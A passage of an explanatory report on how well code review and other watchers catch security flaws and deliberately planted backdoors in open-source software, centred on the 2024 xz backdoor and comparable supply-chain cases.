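Everyone in the experiment who missed the flaw got both a warning and a second look, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone. The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and the researchers accept that people may be more attentive when they review their own projects. But real changes are often longer and messier than the one they reviewed, which should make flaws harder to find.

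### Do extra reviewers help?

Records from real projects suggest that some review is better than none. Thompson compared 2,881 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, allowing for differences in size, age, popularity and activity. Projects that accepted more changes without a second person's comment had more reported security bugs. Ten more unreviewed changes were associated with 1.7% more reported security bugs.

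Thompson trained a program to estimate what share of each project's bug reports concerned security, because there were 464,280 reports, too many to read. The program's average error in tests was about 4 percentage points, which is large when only about 5% of reports concern security. Random errors like these would be more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one. A bigger problem is that the number of reported bugs depends on how hard people look, as well as on how many bugs exist. Thompson also studied projects that had started reviewing changes partway through their history. Review seemed to reduce security bugs in projects that had many of them, but it may have increased the total number of bug reports.

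The evidence on adding more reviewers is contradictory. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) analysed 159,254 reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 security flaws that got past review into released versions. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain such a flaw, even after the researchers controlled for file size.

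Thompson suggests that this may be "bystander apathy", with each reviewer leaving the work to the others. Developers may equally be asking more people to review code they already consider risky. When Thompson looked for the same pattern across GitHub projects, the typical number of people commenting on a change had no significant relationship with security bugs. But comparing whole projects could easily hide differences between the files within them.

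Another study of Chromium points to the opposite conclusion. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, examined 71 security flaws that reviewers had caught. More than two reviewers had taken part in 39 of these cases (55%), and in three of the 39, somebody had called in a security expert, who then found the flaw.

The three researchers saw this as initial evidence for using more than two reviewers, but they did not report how often reviews that missed a flaw had involved more than two people. If that figure was also about 55%, the extra reviewers made no difference.

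*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw with 374 that had missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw if the change was spread over many directories, and more likely to catch it if the review took longer. To the researchers' surprise, people who had done more reviews missed more flaws. Perhaps they have less time for each change or get the harder ones.

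These field studies are not conclusive, because nobody assigned reviewers to changes at random, but the kind of experience a reviewer has seems to matter. General experience did not help in the studies by Edmundson's and Paul's teams, whereas Meneely and colleagues found fewer flaws in files whose reviewers had previously helped review security fixes. Adding a reviewer who has dealt with security flaws therefore probably helps more than adding one who has not.

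The software engineer Robert Glass objected to Linus's law, arguing that the gain from extra reviewers soon levels off. Earlier research on formal code inspections had led to similar advice. Di Biase and colleagues cite Votta's recommendation to involve only the author and one reviewer, though his reason was that meetings were hard to arrange.

The results of Braz and colleagues suggest how soon the gain from adding reviewers might level off. If a project drew reviewers at random from their participants and each read the code alone, one reviewer would catch the SQL injection 65% of the time, two would catch it 88% of the time and three 96%, so a fourth would add little. For the missing quantity check, a second reviewer would raise the chance from 21% to 38%. Ten would raise it to 91%, though the tenth would add only 2.5 percentage points. Glass's objection is therefore strongest for well-known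 flaws. The gain continues for longer with obscure ones, but few projects have that many reviewers. The largest group in the 71 successful reviews that di Biase and colleagues studied had eight people, and only one person reviewed the Heartbleed code before its release.

### Some flaws are harder to see than others

Reviewers also rarely discuss security. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments by Chromium reviewers and found that only 11, or about 1%, raised a real security concern. Most changes probably don't warrant one, but a reviewer who seldom thinks about security may not think about it when it matters.

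In Chromium OS, reviewers' chance of catching a flaw depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which anyone can recognise from a single line. But they missed 72 of the 81 cases in which a program failed to check its input properly, and 62 of the 65 in which it kept using something, such as a piece of memory, that it had already released. Paul and colleagues explain that to spot such flaws, a reviewer often has to run the code or understand much more of it than the change shows.

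These proportions depend partly on how the researchers searched, because they found the caught flaws by searching review comments for security terms and took the missed ones from a list of known bugs. The proportions therefore don't measure how likely an average reviewer is to miss each type. The differences between types are more trustworthy, though not all of them hold everywhere. Reviewers in Chromium OS caught 42 of 58 errors in handling memory limits, but in the Chromium browser such errors made up a larger share of the missed flaws than of the caught ones.

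Heartbleed was both a memory error and a failure to check input. Its author, its reviewer and most of the available tools failed to catch the missing check, and the experiment with the holiday program suggests that many other programmers would have missed it too. Braz and colleagues propose giving reviewers a security checklist to remind them to ask about missing checks every time, but they did not test whether it works.

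## What caught the xz backdoor?

A programmer who was testing a database caught the xz backdoor in March 2024, about five weeks after somebody had planted it. Heartbleed, which nobody had tried to hide, went undetected for more than two years. The backdoor was found much sooner because it used too much processor time and set off warnings in a memory checker. Other people had already seen some of these effects and taken them for an ordinary bug.

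The backdoor was in XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing data. Many Linux distributions (versions of Linux bundled with thousands of other programs) include it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had been in charge of XZ Utils since 2009, according to Schneier.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first small change to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). It was harmless, and the next few seem to have been as well. In April 2022 somebody called Jigar Kumar began to complain that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's work, and somebody called Dennis Ens soon joined in. Collin answered in June that he had long-term mental health problems, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of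 the project. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* also reports that some accounts that had pushed for changes at xz had encryption keys created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses only one name, told The Intercept that the accounts fitted a familiar pattern of coordinated fakes but might still be a coincidence. Molly saw no indication of whether a government, a hacking group or a single rogue developer was behind the attack.

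By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could add changes to xz without asking anyone. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023 and two days later arranged to receive the bug reports about xz from Google's automated testing service. Other bug reports had been going to both maintainers since November 2022, so Jia Tan would now receive reports from both sources, including any about Jia Tan's own malicious changes.

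Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day. Part of the code was in files that people seldom read closely, and part was only in the packaged release. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on an affected computer without logging in. On 26 February, Debian, one of the larger distributions, added the new version to its "unstable" branch, where new software goes first. Jia Tan then wrote to Richard Jones of Red Hat to get it into Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors. A second backdoored version, 5.6.1, followed on 9 March.

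### Half a second of processor time

Andres Freund works at Microsoft on PostgreSQL, a free database, and specialises in making it faster. He told his story on the programmers' podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) ten days after he made the backdoor public. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that he hadn't noticed any delay when logging in, although people often say that a slow login made him suspicious.

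Andres Freund was checking whether a colleague's change would make the PostgreSQL database 1 or 2 percent slower. His measurements varied too much to tell, so he looked for other programs that might be disturbing them. He kept seeing sshd, the program that handles remote logins. Machines on the internet constantly receive automated attempts to guess a login, and sshd should have rejected these almost at once. Instead, each attempt was using about half a second of processor time.

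Freund had been running tests for several hours before he decided to look into this, and even then, he said, "I think I stopped investigating and started investigating a couple times." A tool that shows where a program spends its time led him to xz's code library, which a login had no obvious reason to use. Then he remembered that about a month earlier, after a software update, a memory checker called Valgrind had reported errors in his automated database tests. He couldn't explain them and had to travel, so he silenced the warning. The same names from the xz library appeared in those reports and in his measurements. Freund isn't sure that he would have pursued the second clue without the first.

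It took him a couple of hours to be sure that something was wrong and a few days to find out what. At first he suspected Debian's packager, or somebody who had broken into Debian's systems, and started writing a report to Debian alone. Then he found the same malicious code in the release that the xz project had published. One of xz's maintainers had added the files it used and had been active over several weeks, so a break-in seemed unlikely. Normally he would have told the project's security contact, but that was the same maintainer, Jia Tan.

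Freund told Debian's security team and a private mailing list for Linux distributions. Debian went back to an older version of xz on 28 March, and the next day Freund published his findings in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). In it, he said he was not a security researcher.

### Who had seen it before?

Packagers, who prepare programs for a distribution, had the first chance to catch the backdoor. On 29 February an Ubuntu developer asked for version 5.6.0 because it unpacked files 60% faster in his tests (Nader, 2024, *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*). A month later he wrote that he had forgotten about the request. Debian's packagers moved 5.6.0 from unstable to the more settled "testing" branch on 5 March, according to the Debian Package Tracker. On 14 March Belka submitted 5.6.1 to IPFire, another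 Linux-based system, with release notes that described the memory errors as false reports (Belka, 2024, *xz*). There is no sign that any of them saw anything odd in the code.

People disagree about whether packagers should have caught the backdoor. A contributor to Debian's developer mailing list (2024) had assumed that packagers routinely compared each release with the public source code, but learned that this was "not universal". The contributor thought an automatic comparison might have protected Debian. But a Debian developer who later audited the package concluded in Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian* that even a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor, partly because honest releases also differ from the source in many ways. He thought only another xz developer could have seen that one of the changes was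 out of place. Collin was the only other maintainer, so perhaps only one person was qualified to notice this clue.

Users of Gentoo, another distribution, saw crashes on the day of the release. The crashes seem to have come from a genuine bug in the same version, and the backdoor wasn't active on Gentoo, so this was less of a near miss than it sounds. James (2024), in *app-arch/xz-utils*, treated the problem as an ordinary build failure, which it probably was, and worked around it on 4 March.

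The closest call came that same day on Red Hat's bug tracker. Scott (2024), in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, reported that about 130 of the roughly 1,000 tests in a performance-monitoring project had started to fail over the weekend. He correctly suspected the new version of xz. Jones could not reproduce the errors at first, but six hours later he did, and found that even a program that did nothing triggered them if it was linked to xz's library. He switched off the feature that seemed to be involved, and Scott's tests passed again.

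On 9 March Jones closed the report because version 5.6.1 contained a fix, which Jia Tan had written. After Freund's announcement, Jones wrote on the discussion site Hacker News (2024), "We even worked with him to fix the valgrind issue." Another developer then pointed out, under Scott's original report, that Jia Tan had used the bug as an excuse to enlarge the backdoor. A third read the description of the fix, found it "somewhat plausible", and doubted he would have been suspicious.

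| Watcher | Looked | Noticed | Recognised harm | Reported | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packagers, from 26 February | Some may have | No | No | No | Passed the release on |
| Gentoo, 24 February to 4 March | Yes | A different bug | No | As a bug | Worked around it |
| Scott and Jones, 4 to 9 March | Yes | Yes | No | As a bug | Worked around it, then accepted 5.6.1 |
| Freund, about a month before his discovery | Yes | Yes | No | No | Silenced the warning |
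| Freund, late March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Distributions withdrew the release |

Nine days after the release, Scott and Jones had found a symptom of the backdoor and identified the library responsible. They reported the fault, narrowed it down and fixed it, which would have been enough if the maintainer had been honest. It was also reasonable to treat the fault as a bug, because nearly all memory errors are accidental.

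Jia Tan kept using the errors to argue for upgrading. In *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, Tan (2024) asked Ubuntu on 28 March to take 5.6.1 because it stopped the Valgrind warnings. About fifteen hours later, Murray (2024) declined, saying that Debian had just reverted it.

### Did openness work, or luck?

Molly told The Intercept that the discovery was "only possible due to the open nature of the project". There is good evidence for this. Freund had nothing to do with xz, yet he could trace a fault in his own tests to the compression library, read its code, and look up who had added the code at fault. A customer of a closed product could have measured the same delay, but would probably have had to complain to the manufacturer and wait.

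Openness also helped after Freund reported the backdoor. Another programmer, Florian Weimer, isolated the malicious code, which Freund had examined only as part of a larger program. Within about a week, others had worked out that only the holder of a particular secret key could use the backdoor. Strangers used the old mailing-list messages to reconstruct more than two years of manipulation in a few days. The remedy was to go back to an earlier version. Raymond was right in this case to predict that once many people are working on a problem, the fix will be obvious to someone.

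The backdoor also did not spread far. No stable version of Debian was known to be affected when Bonaccorso issued Debian's warning (*xz-utils security update*, 2024), and Freund wrote that the other distributions with the backdoor had mostly put it in pre-release versions. This was only partly luck, because distributions test new software on volunteers first so that people with unusual set-ups find its faults before everyone else does. Freund was one of those people. Still, the backdoor was already in the beta version of Fedora 40.

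Bryan Cantrill, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested to Freund that openness had also helped by forcing the attackers into concealment so elaborate that it may have caused the slowdown. Freund didn't think the concealment in the release had slowed anything down. He thought the attackers could have put all of the code in the public source and "nobody would have noticed, to be honest".

If he is right, code review did nothing to catch the backdoor. Nobody objected to any of its code in the five weeks before Freund discovered it, and Collin had worked with Jia Tan for two years. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), promises an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but says it is taking much longer than he expected. The attackers gave themselves away by writing a backdoor that was slow and caused errors, which better programmers might have avoided.

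One reader of LWN wrote that "we just got very, very lucky". Freund replied that the discovery had "Really required a lot of coincidences", and on the podcast he named several:

- He happened to be measuring speed. Before other PostgreSQL releases he had spent more of his time reviewing and finishing code.
- The server he was using had slow processor cores, which exaggerated the delay.
- He had switched off password logins. Otherwise he might have put the extra processor time down to encryption.
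- He was building his test software with a setting that helps with measuring speed, and this setting also brought out the memory errors.
- Debian had not yet moved to version 5.6.1, and Freund isn't sure he would have solved the puzzle if it had. Debian accepted that version on 27 March, the day before it learned of the backdoor.

Freund is unsure how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted. He doubts it would have been years, but thinks people would most likely have found it while investigating a break-in, after it had already done some harm. Optimized by Otto estimates that discovery would have taken months or years.

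Another programmer may have unknowingly contributed to the discovery. On 29 February he proposed removing the link through which the backdoor reached the login program, as part of a general effort to make a central component of Linux depend on fewer libraries. Freund believes the attackers anticipated the change and rushed their release. If so, routine maintenance led to some of the mistakes that exposed them. The change would apparently have defeated the attack in later versions of Linux even if nobody had discovered it. Anderson hoped for a similar benefit from making the security-critical part of a system smaller, which would leave fewer bugs to find.

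The two readings mostly concern different steps. Openness probably did little to help anyone notice the backdoor, since people also measure the speed of closed programs. It mattered afterwards, when Freund had to trace an odd measurement to a malicious maintainer. Luck mattered most between noticing and tracing. The memory errors turned up independently in Scott's tests and in Freund's, so somebody was quite likely to notice something. It was much less likely that one of them would see a second symptom, remember the first, know enough about how Linux works internally to connect them, and have a day without meetings to investigate.

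Catching one backdoor also can't show how often such attacks fail, because others without symptoms might still be in place. Freund suspects that the same attackers had tried to become maintainers of other projects. His Mastodon post about the find, from the account AndresFreundTec, begins "I accidentally found a security issue". He apparently also wrote a reply below it, which predicts many more such attacks, some of them more successful.

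### Searching for the next Jia Tan

Jia Tan's work on xz left a detailed public record, and researchers have since asked whether software could have detected it. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected the records of xz and 19 other projects that the same central component of Linux depends on. Of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes to these projects, 40 had merged their own change at least once without anyone else reviewing it.

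Nealon then narrowed the list of 40. Nineteen had made their first unreviewed merge within two years of joining the project, and seven of those had joined in the past four years. Removing three whose records did not show the first unreviewed merge coming after the first contribution left four people. One was Jia Tan, who had made 24 unreviewed merges, the first after ten months.

Nealon looked into the other three and found innocent explanations. One appeared to work for the same company as the project's maintainer. Another had contributed for years under an older email address. The third had met the previous maintainer in person and taken over the project. This person had looked more suspicious than Jia Tan on both measures, having started merging unreviewed changes after only two months and done so 43 times.

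A second search was for people who had written a large share of a project's changes in a short time. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of the changes to xz while being active for 12.5% of its history. This search also ended with four names, again including Jia Tan and the innocent newcomer with the 43 merges.

Nealon considers both searches good signals for similar projects, but the results can't support that conclusion. Jia Tan was in the data from the start, and Nealon chose the criteria from published descriptions of what Jia Tan had done. She set the cut-offs after seeing the first results. With 40 people and several characteristics to choose from, you can usually find cut-offs that leave a handful of names, including the one you already know. Jia Tan was also the only known attacker in the data, so the filter wasn't tested on any attacker it hadn't been built around.

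Even if Nealon had fixed the cut-offs in advance, one success would have been weak evidence that the filter works. A filter that catches only half of malicious developers has an even chance of passing a test with a single attacker. A fairer test would apply the same cut-offs to other projects where someone is known to have planted malicious code.

Other warning signs have the same weakness. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) found that Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin, and added the backdoor at unusual times of day. But Jia Tan had sometimes submitted harmless work at unusual times too, and a comparison with one honest maintainer can't show what is normal for other honest maintainers.

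The fake accounts are no easier to pick out in advance. Freund said he had seen people behave worse than Kumar under long-standing email addresses. In *A few relevant quotes*, a programmer who comments on LWN as pizza (2024) objected that "everyone has to start somewhere" and that he too has hardly any public history on GitHub.

Nealon's false alarms may be the more useful result. The three innocent people flagged in 20 important projects are few enough to check by hand, but at the same rate a search of a million contributors would flag about 1,500. Nealon advises against presuming bad intent when following up such a signal, because honest contributors also have reasons to use an alias and suspicion could drive away volunteers. Collin, for one, was already short of help when Jia Tan arrived.

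## How often is planted code caught?

Nobody knows what share of planted code is caught, because nobody knows how much is still hidden. The known cases do show who notices planted code and what gives it away. In most of the cases caught fastest, an outsider had broken into a server or hijacked an account. When a trusted maintainer planted the code, as with xz, discovery took weeks and began when someone noticed an odd side effect.

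### Two break-ins

In November 2003 somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines that looked like a routine check but would have let an attacker take over a computer. The master copy was in a separate system called BitKeeper. Larry McVoy (2003), whose company made BitKeeper and ran the server, explained on the Linux mailing list that a program compared the copy with the master every night and emailed him if they differed. He saw the email in the morning, ruled out a fault in his own software, and corrected the copy that afternoon, within 24 hours.

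An automatic comparison with the master copy exposed the 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux. Miller and Barr, in *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, called the detection a "stunning verification" of Linus's law, but a reader of Princeton CITP's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted* pointed out that the comparison tool wasn't open source. The comparison worked because the intruder had bypassed the normal approval process. If a maintainer had added the same lines to the master copy, the program would have copied them across and found no difference. Torvalds told Miller and Barr that such a change to a project's core code could be "very hard to detect". Nobody has identified the intruder, according to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*.

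Human reviewers deserve more credit in the PHP case. In March 2021 somebody added a backdoor to the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, under the name of its founder, Rasmus Lerdorf. Other developers found it while reading newly added changes and removed it after about two hours, according to iTnews' *PHP suffers supply-chain attack*. The attacker put it back under the name of the maintainer Nikita Popov, and another developer, Levi Morrison, removed it again, according to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021). The code never reached ordinary users. Review worked, but the backdoor was easy to catch because the attacker had made little effort to hide what the code did.

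### A maintainer who meant harm

The event-stream case is closer to xz. Event-stream was a package (a ready-made component) that JavaScript programmers could download from the npm package registry, and it had about 1.5 million downloads a week. In the late summer of 2018, a stranger offered to help its maintainer, who had written more than 450 packages, and received the right to publish new versions. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* classifies the attack as the work of a malicious maintainer.

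On 9 September, after some harmless changes, the newcomer made event-stream depend on a second package. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), the malicious version of that package followed on 5 October. It targeted only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet program, and did nothing on other programmers' computers. The code was meant to steal from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

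On 29 October a developer asked why another program, which used event-stream, was printing a warning about an outdated encryption function. The warning appeared only because a new version of the software that runs JavaScript had started to discourage that function. On 20 November, Ayrton Sparling worked out that the code causing the warning was malicious. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* puts the time undetected at two and a half months, but this includes the weeks before the malicious version came out on 5 October. That version went undetected for 46 days.

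Six more days passed before npm removed the package. npm wrote that its security team had learned of the problem on the morning of 26 November. The developer who had first seen the warning disputed this. He had filled in npm's report form the day after Sparling's discovery, got an error page, and then posted a public message to the company. It was Thanksgiving week, and nobody at npm was reading such messages. By then the malicious code was in several released versions of Copay.

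### Noticed in 2007, in use until 2013

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. NIST included it in a 2006 standard, with the support of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2007 two cryptographers at Microsoft, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen its constants might also hold a secret number that would let them predict its output. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. Two people at the company Certicom had described the same possibility in a 2005 patent application, before NIST published the standard.

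Experts had noticed and reported the weakness, but the standard stayed in force, perhaps partly because many cryptographers expected nobody to choose such a slow method. The security company RSA, however, had made it the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents had suggested that the NSA was behind the weakness. No one has proved that anyone held the secret number.

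The delay did harm in at least one case. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls during an internal review. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC about three years earlier. The change would have let the intruder read supposedly private traffic.

| Case | Who planted it | Who or what noticed | Sign | Time undetected |
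|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | An intruder | An automatic comparison | Two copies differed | Less than a day |
| event-stream, 2018 | A new maintainer | A developer, then Sparling | An unexplained warning | 46 days |
| PHP, 2021 | Somebody using other developers' names | PHP developers | The code itself | About two hours |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Unproven | Cryptographers | Unexplained constants | About a year, then six more in use |

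Only event-stream and xz certainly involved a malicious developer rather than an intruder. The planted code went undetected for 46 days in event-stream and about five weeks in xz, but two cases are too few for an average. In both cases, somebody was puzzled by a fault in another program and traced it back to the planted code.

### A deliberate test

In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would accept flawed patches, or proposed changes, by submitting a few under false names. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reviewed the incident in May 2021 and concluded that maintainers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch. The maintainers did accept one patch that the researchers had intended to be flawed, but it was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

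This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the detection rate. A patch that maintainers ignore stays out even if nobody notices the flaw. The sample was also tiny. Reviewers who catch only 70% of bad patches would still stop four in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). And the patches came from strangers, whom maintainers have little reason to trust, whereas Jia Tan had worked on xz for more than two years and could add changes without anyone's approval.

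The board also reported that Linux developers had rechecked 435 earlier patches from the same university. They found 39 that still needed fixing, and later changes had already repaired another 25. So about 15% were faulty when maintainers accepted them, apparently through honest mistakes. A deliberately planted flaw among those 64 might have looked no different from the rest.

### Why code rarely reveals intent

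*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 18 people from 17 companies about attacks on the components used to build software. The participants thought they could infer intent only from what a change ends up doing, and ordinary bugs can do the same damage. One participant said that a single change shows little compared with everything a person has contributed over time. That is probably true, but Jia Tan's record consisted mostly of useful work.

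Some participants treat every change as possibly malicious, so they don't have to judge anyone's character. But few projects have the staff to check everything with equal suspicion.

Four months later, 12 people from six US government agencies reached similar conclusions at a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026). The participants considered current malware detectors "not particularly good". They were more confident about recognising that code had been disguised than about deciding whether it was malicious. One participant brought up Linus's law and said that in practice no one is really reviewing the code. The PHP case shows that this is an exaggeration, and these were anonymous opinions from a small group. Still, they suggest that people who protect government systems don't rely on many reviewers to catch malicious code.

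The officials disagreed about what to do instead. Some organisations already check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use. Other participants objected that anonymity is part of open-source culture, and that people can still see an anonymous contributor's reputation and working methods. Checking identities might have exposed Jia Tan, but it would not stop attackers who hijack a real, respected person's account.

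### From months to hours?

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covers 174 malicious packages published on package registries between 2015 and 2019. On average, 209 days passed before anyone publicly reported them, and the longest case took 1,216 days.

Some recent attacks ended much sooner. On 8 September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other very popular npm packages into giving up his login, then published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. Security researchers noticed almost at once, and the maintainer and npm started removing the versions about two hours later. On 31 March 2026 attackers hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, which programs use to fetch data over the internet, and their versions stayed on npm for about three hours. In August 2026 somebody used a hijacked account to add malicious code to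 three packages for the Rust programming language. According to Poireault (2026), *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*, the security company Wiz published an analysis within a few hours and Rust's security team quickly removed the bad versions.

Many of the packages that Ohm and colleagues collected were obscure imitations with names similar to those of popular packages, and few people had reason to look at them. Chalk and axios are among the most widely used packages in the world, and several companies now scan new versions of such packages within minutes. Detection in general has therefore not necessarily become a thousand times faster. A fair comparison would need the recent average for all malicious packages, including the obscure ones.

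Planted code can also do damage within a few hours. Wiz estimated that the malicious versions of chalk and debug reached about one in ten of the cloud systems it examined before those versions were removed. In May 2026 attackers poisoned 170 legitimate packages within five hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026).

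One participant in the government meeting described a simple defence of waiting between a day and several weeks before installing a new version. That would have protected people from the bad versions of chalk and axios. It works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and a two-week wait would not have been enough for xz or event-stream.

### Noisy theft and quiet access

Most of the attackers in the cases caught quickly had hijacked someone else's account. They had to hurry because the real owner could notice and take the account back. Their code also tried to steal from every computer it reached, which gave many people and tools a chance to detect it. A malicious maintainer can wait, because the account is their own.

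Suppose that each computer on which the code is active has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of exposing it. If the code is active on 30,000 computers, the chance that at least one exposes it within an hour is 95%. If it is active on only five, it has an even chance of going unexposed for 58 days. The same number of people may have installed the package in both cases. The difference is how many of them could see the code do anything. For event-stream, those people accounted for a small part of its 1.5 million weekly downloads.

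The early part of an attack can go unnoticed until a later part draws attention. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* that a hacker had used a developer's account to replace the released files of a tool for managing cloud services with a program that steals secrets. Researchers say the hacker compromised the account in March. If so, somebody could have misused it for about seven months before the theft drew attention.

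A conspicuous attack is easier to catch only if someone is looking for it. PolinRider is a campaign linked to North Korea that steals developers' passwords and cryptocurrency, then uses their accounts to plant the same malicious code in their projects. The security site OpenSourceMalware first documented it on 8 March 2026. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* dates its start to December 2025, but *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports newer evidence that points to February 2025. The campaign therefore ran for between three and thirteen months before anyone described it.

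Most of PolinRider's victims had few watchers. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) reports that 90% of the owners of affected projects newly found in a July 2026 search were individuals. A personal project with a handful of users does not attract the scanners that check a widely used package like axios.

Discovering the campaign did not stop it either, and it was still spreading eight months later. OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 675 affected repositories (online project folders) by March, 1,951 by April and 4,367 by July. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) cites a count by the security company Apiiro of at least 7,609 repositories, belonging to 2,330 accounts, by November. The two companies may count differently, so the growth since July is uncertain, but the attackers hit 2,040 of the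 repositories in Apiiro's count in the eleven days from 27 October.

Nearly all the owners of these projects were victims themselves, so judging them by the code published under their names would have meant accusing more than two thousand innocent people. It can also be unclear whether an attacker chose a particular project. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider caused dozens of npm and Go compromises* (2026) examines whether 20 infected packages were taken over deliberately or infected incidentally by the campaign.

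### Scanners and their false alarms

Registries could scan every new package automatically, but false alarms make this difficult. In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) interviewed people who run PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, and tested three sets of scanning rules. The administrators considered even a 0.1% false-alarm rate too high, but the rules flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. Stricter rules reduced the false alarms but missed too much malware to be useful.

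The administrators' demand is reasonable given how many false alarms a scanner can raise. If a registry receives 10,000 harmless new versions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms, and a rate of 15% means 1,500. Somebody has to investigate each one. Vu and colleagues found that outside researchers had taken over much of this work. These researchers run their own scanners, discard the false alarms and send the administrators only the cases that look real. This is a form of many eyes, but it relies on a few specialists, many of whom work for companies that sell security products.

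Newer scanners that use AI do much better in tests. Zahan and colleagues reported in 2024 that 99% of the packages flagged by a scanner built on the language model GPT-4 were malicious, but so were 43% of all the packages in their test. Their results imply that the scanner caught about 95% of the malicious packages and flagged roughly 0.7% of the harmless ones. If only one new version in 1,000 were malicious, about 12% of the scanner's alarms would be real. The scanner would be a big improvement on the tools that Vu and colleagues tested, but its false-alarm rate would still be several times the rate that PyPI's administrators had called too high.

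Companies that sell scanners may also have little reason to limit how many alerts they raise. Hamer and colleagues report that participants in the government meeting compared the output of security tools to a firehose and suspected that so many alerts were meant to make the tools look valuable.

### Counting what nobody has found

The detection times in this section all come from cases that somebody eventually caught. Suppose attackers plant 20 backdoors in a year, and watchers find ten within a day and never find the others. The public record would show ten cases with an average detection time of less than a day, which would look excellent even though half the attacks had succeeded.

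Princeton CITP wrote in 2003 that there must be some attempts to insert malicious code into proprietary software, but "we don't know how many people try, or how quickly they are caught". A company that finds a backdoor in its own product may fix it without telling anyone. Open-source projects can rarely keep these discoveries secret, so they may appear to have more planted code than proprietary products even if they have less. The public knows equally little about undiscovered cases in both.

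Biologists have a method for estimating the size of a population they cannot count, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. Software engineers use the same idea for flaws. Suppose that one search of a program finds 20 flaws and a second, independent search finds 15, of which 5 were also in the first group. The second search found 5 of the 20 flaws already known, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, its 15 finds point to a total of about 60:

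20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two searches found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. The smaller the overlap, the more there is left to find.

The method assumes that the population stays the same between searches, but the PolinRider attackers kept adding victims, and some earlier victims had probably cleaned up or deleted their projects. OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 1,951 infected repositories by April and found 2,417 in July, with only two in common. The formula would give a total of about 2.4 million (1,951 × 2,417 / 2), which is not credible. OpenSourceMalware does believe that its own total is too low, partly because its searches cannot cover deleted or private repositories.

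For planted flaws, the error is likely to go the other way, making the estimate too low, because the method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. A program might have 40 ordinary flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in a search, and 60 well-hidden ones, each with a 5% chance. Two searches would each find about 23 flaws, with about ten in common. The method would then estimate a total of about 52 flaws, when there are 100. Ordinary flaws make up most of both lists, so the lists overlap heavily and the searches look more thorough than they are.

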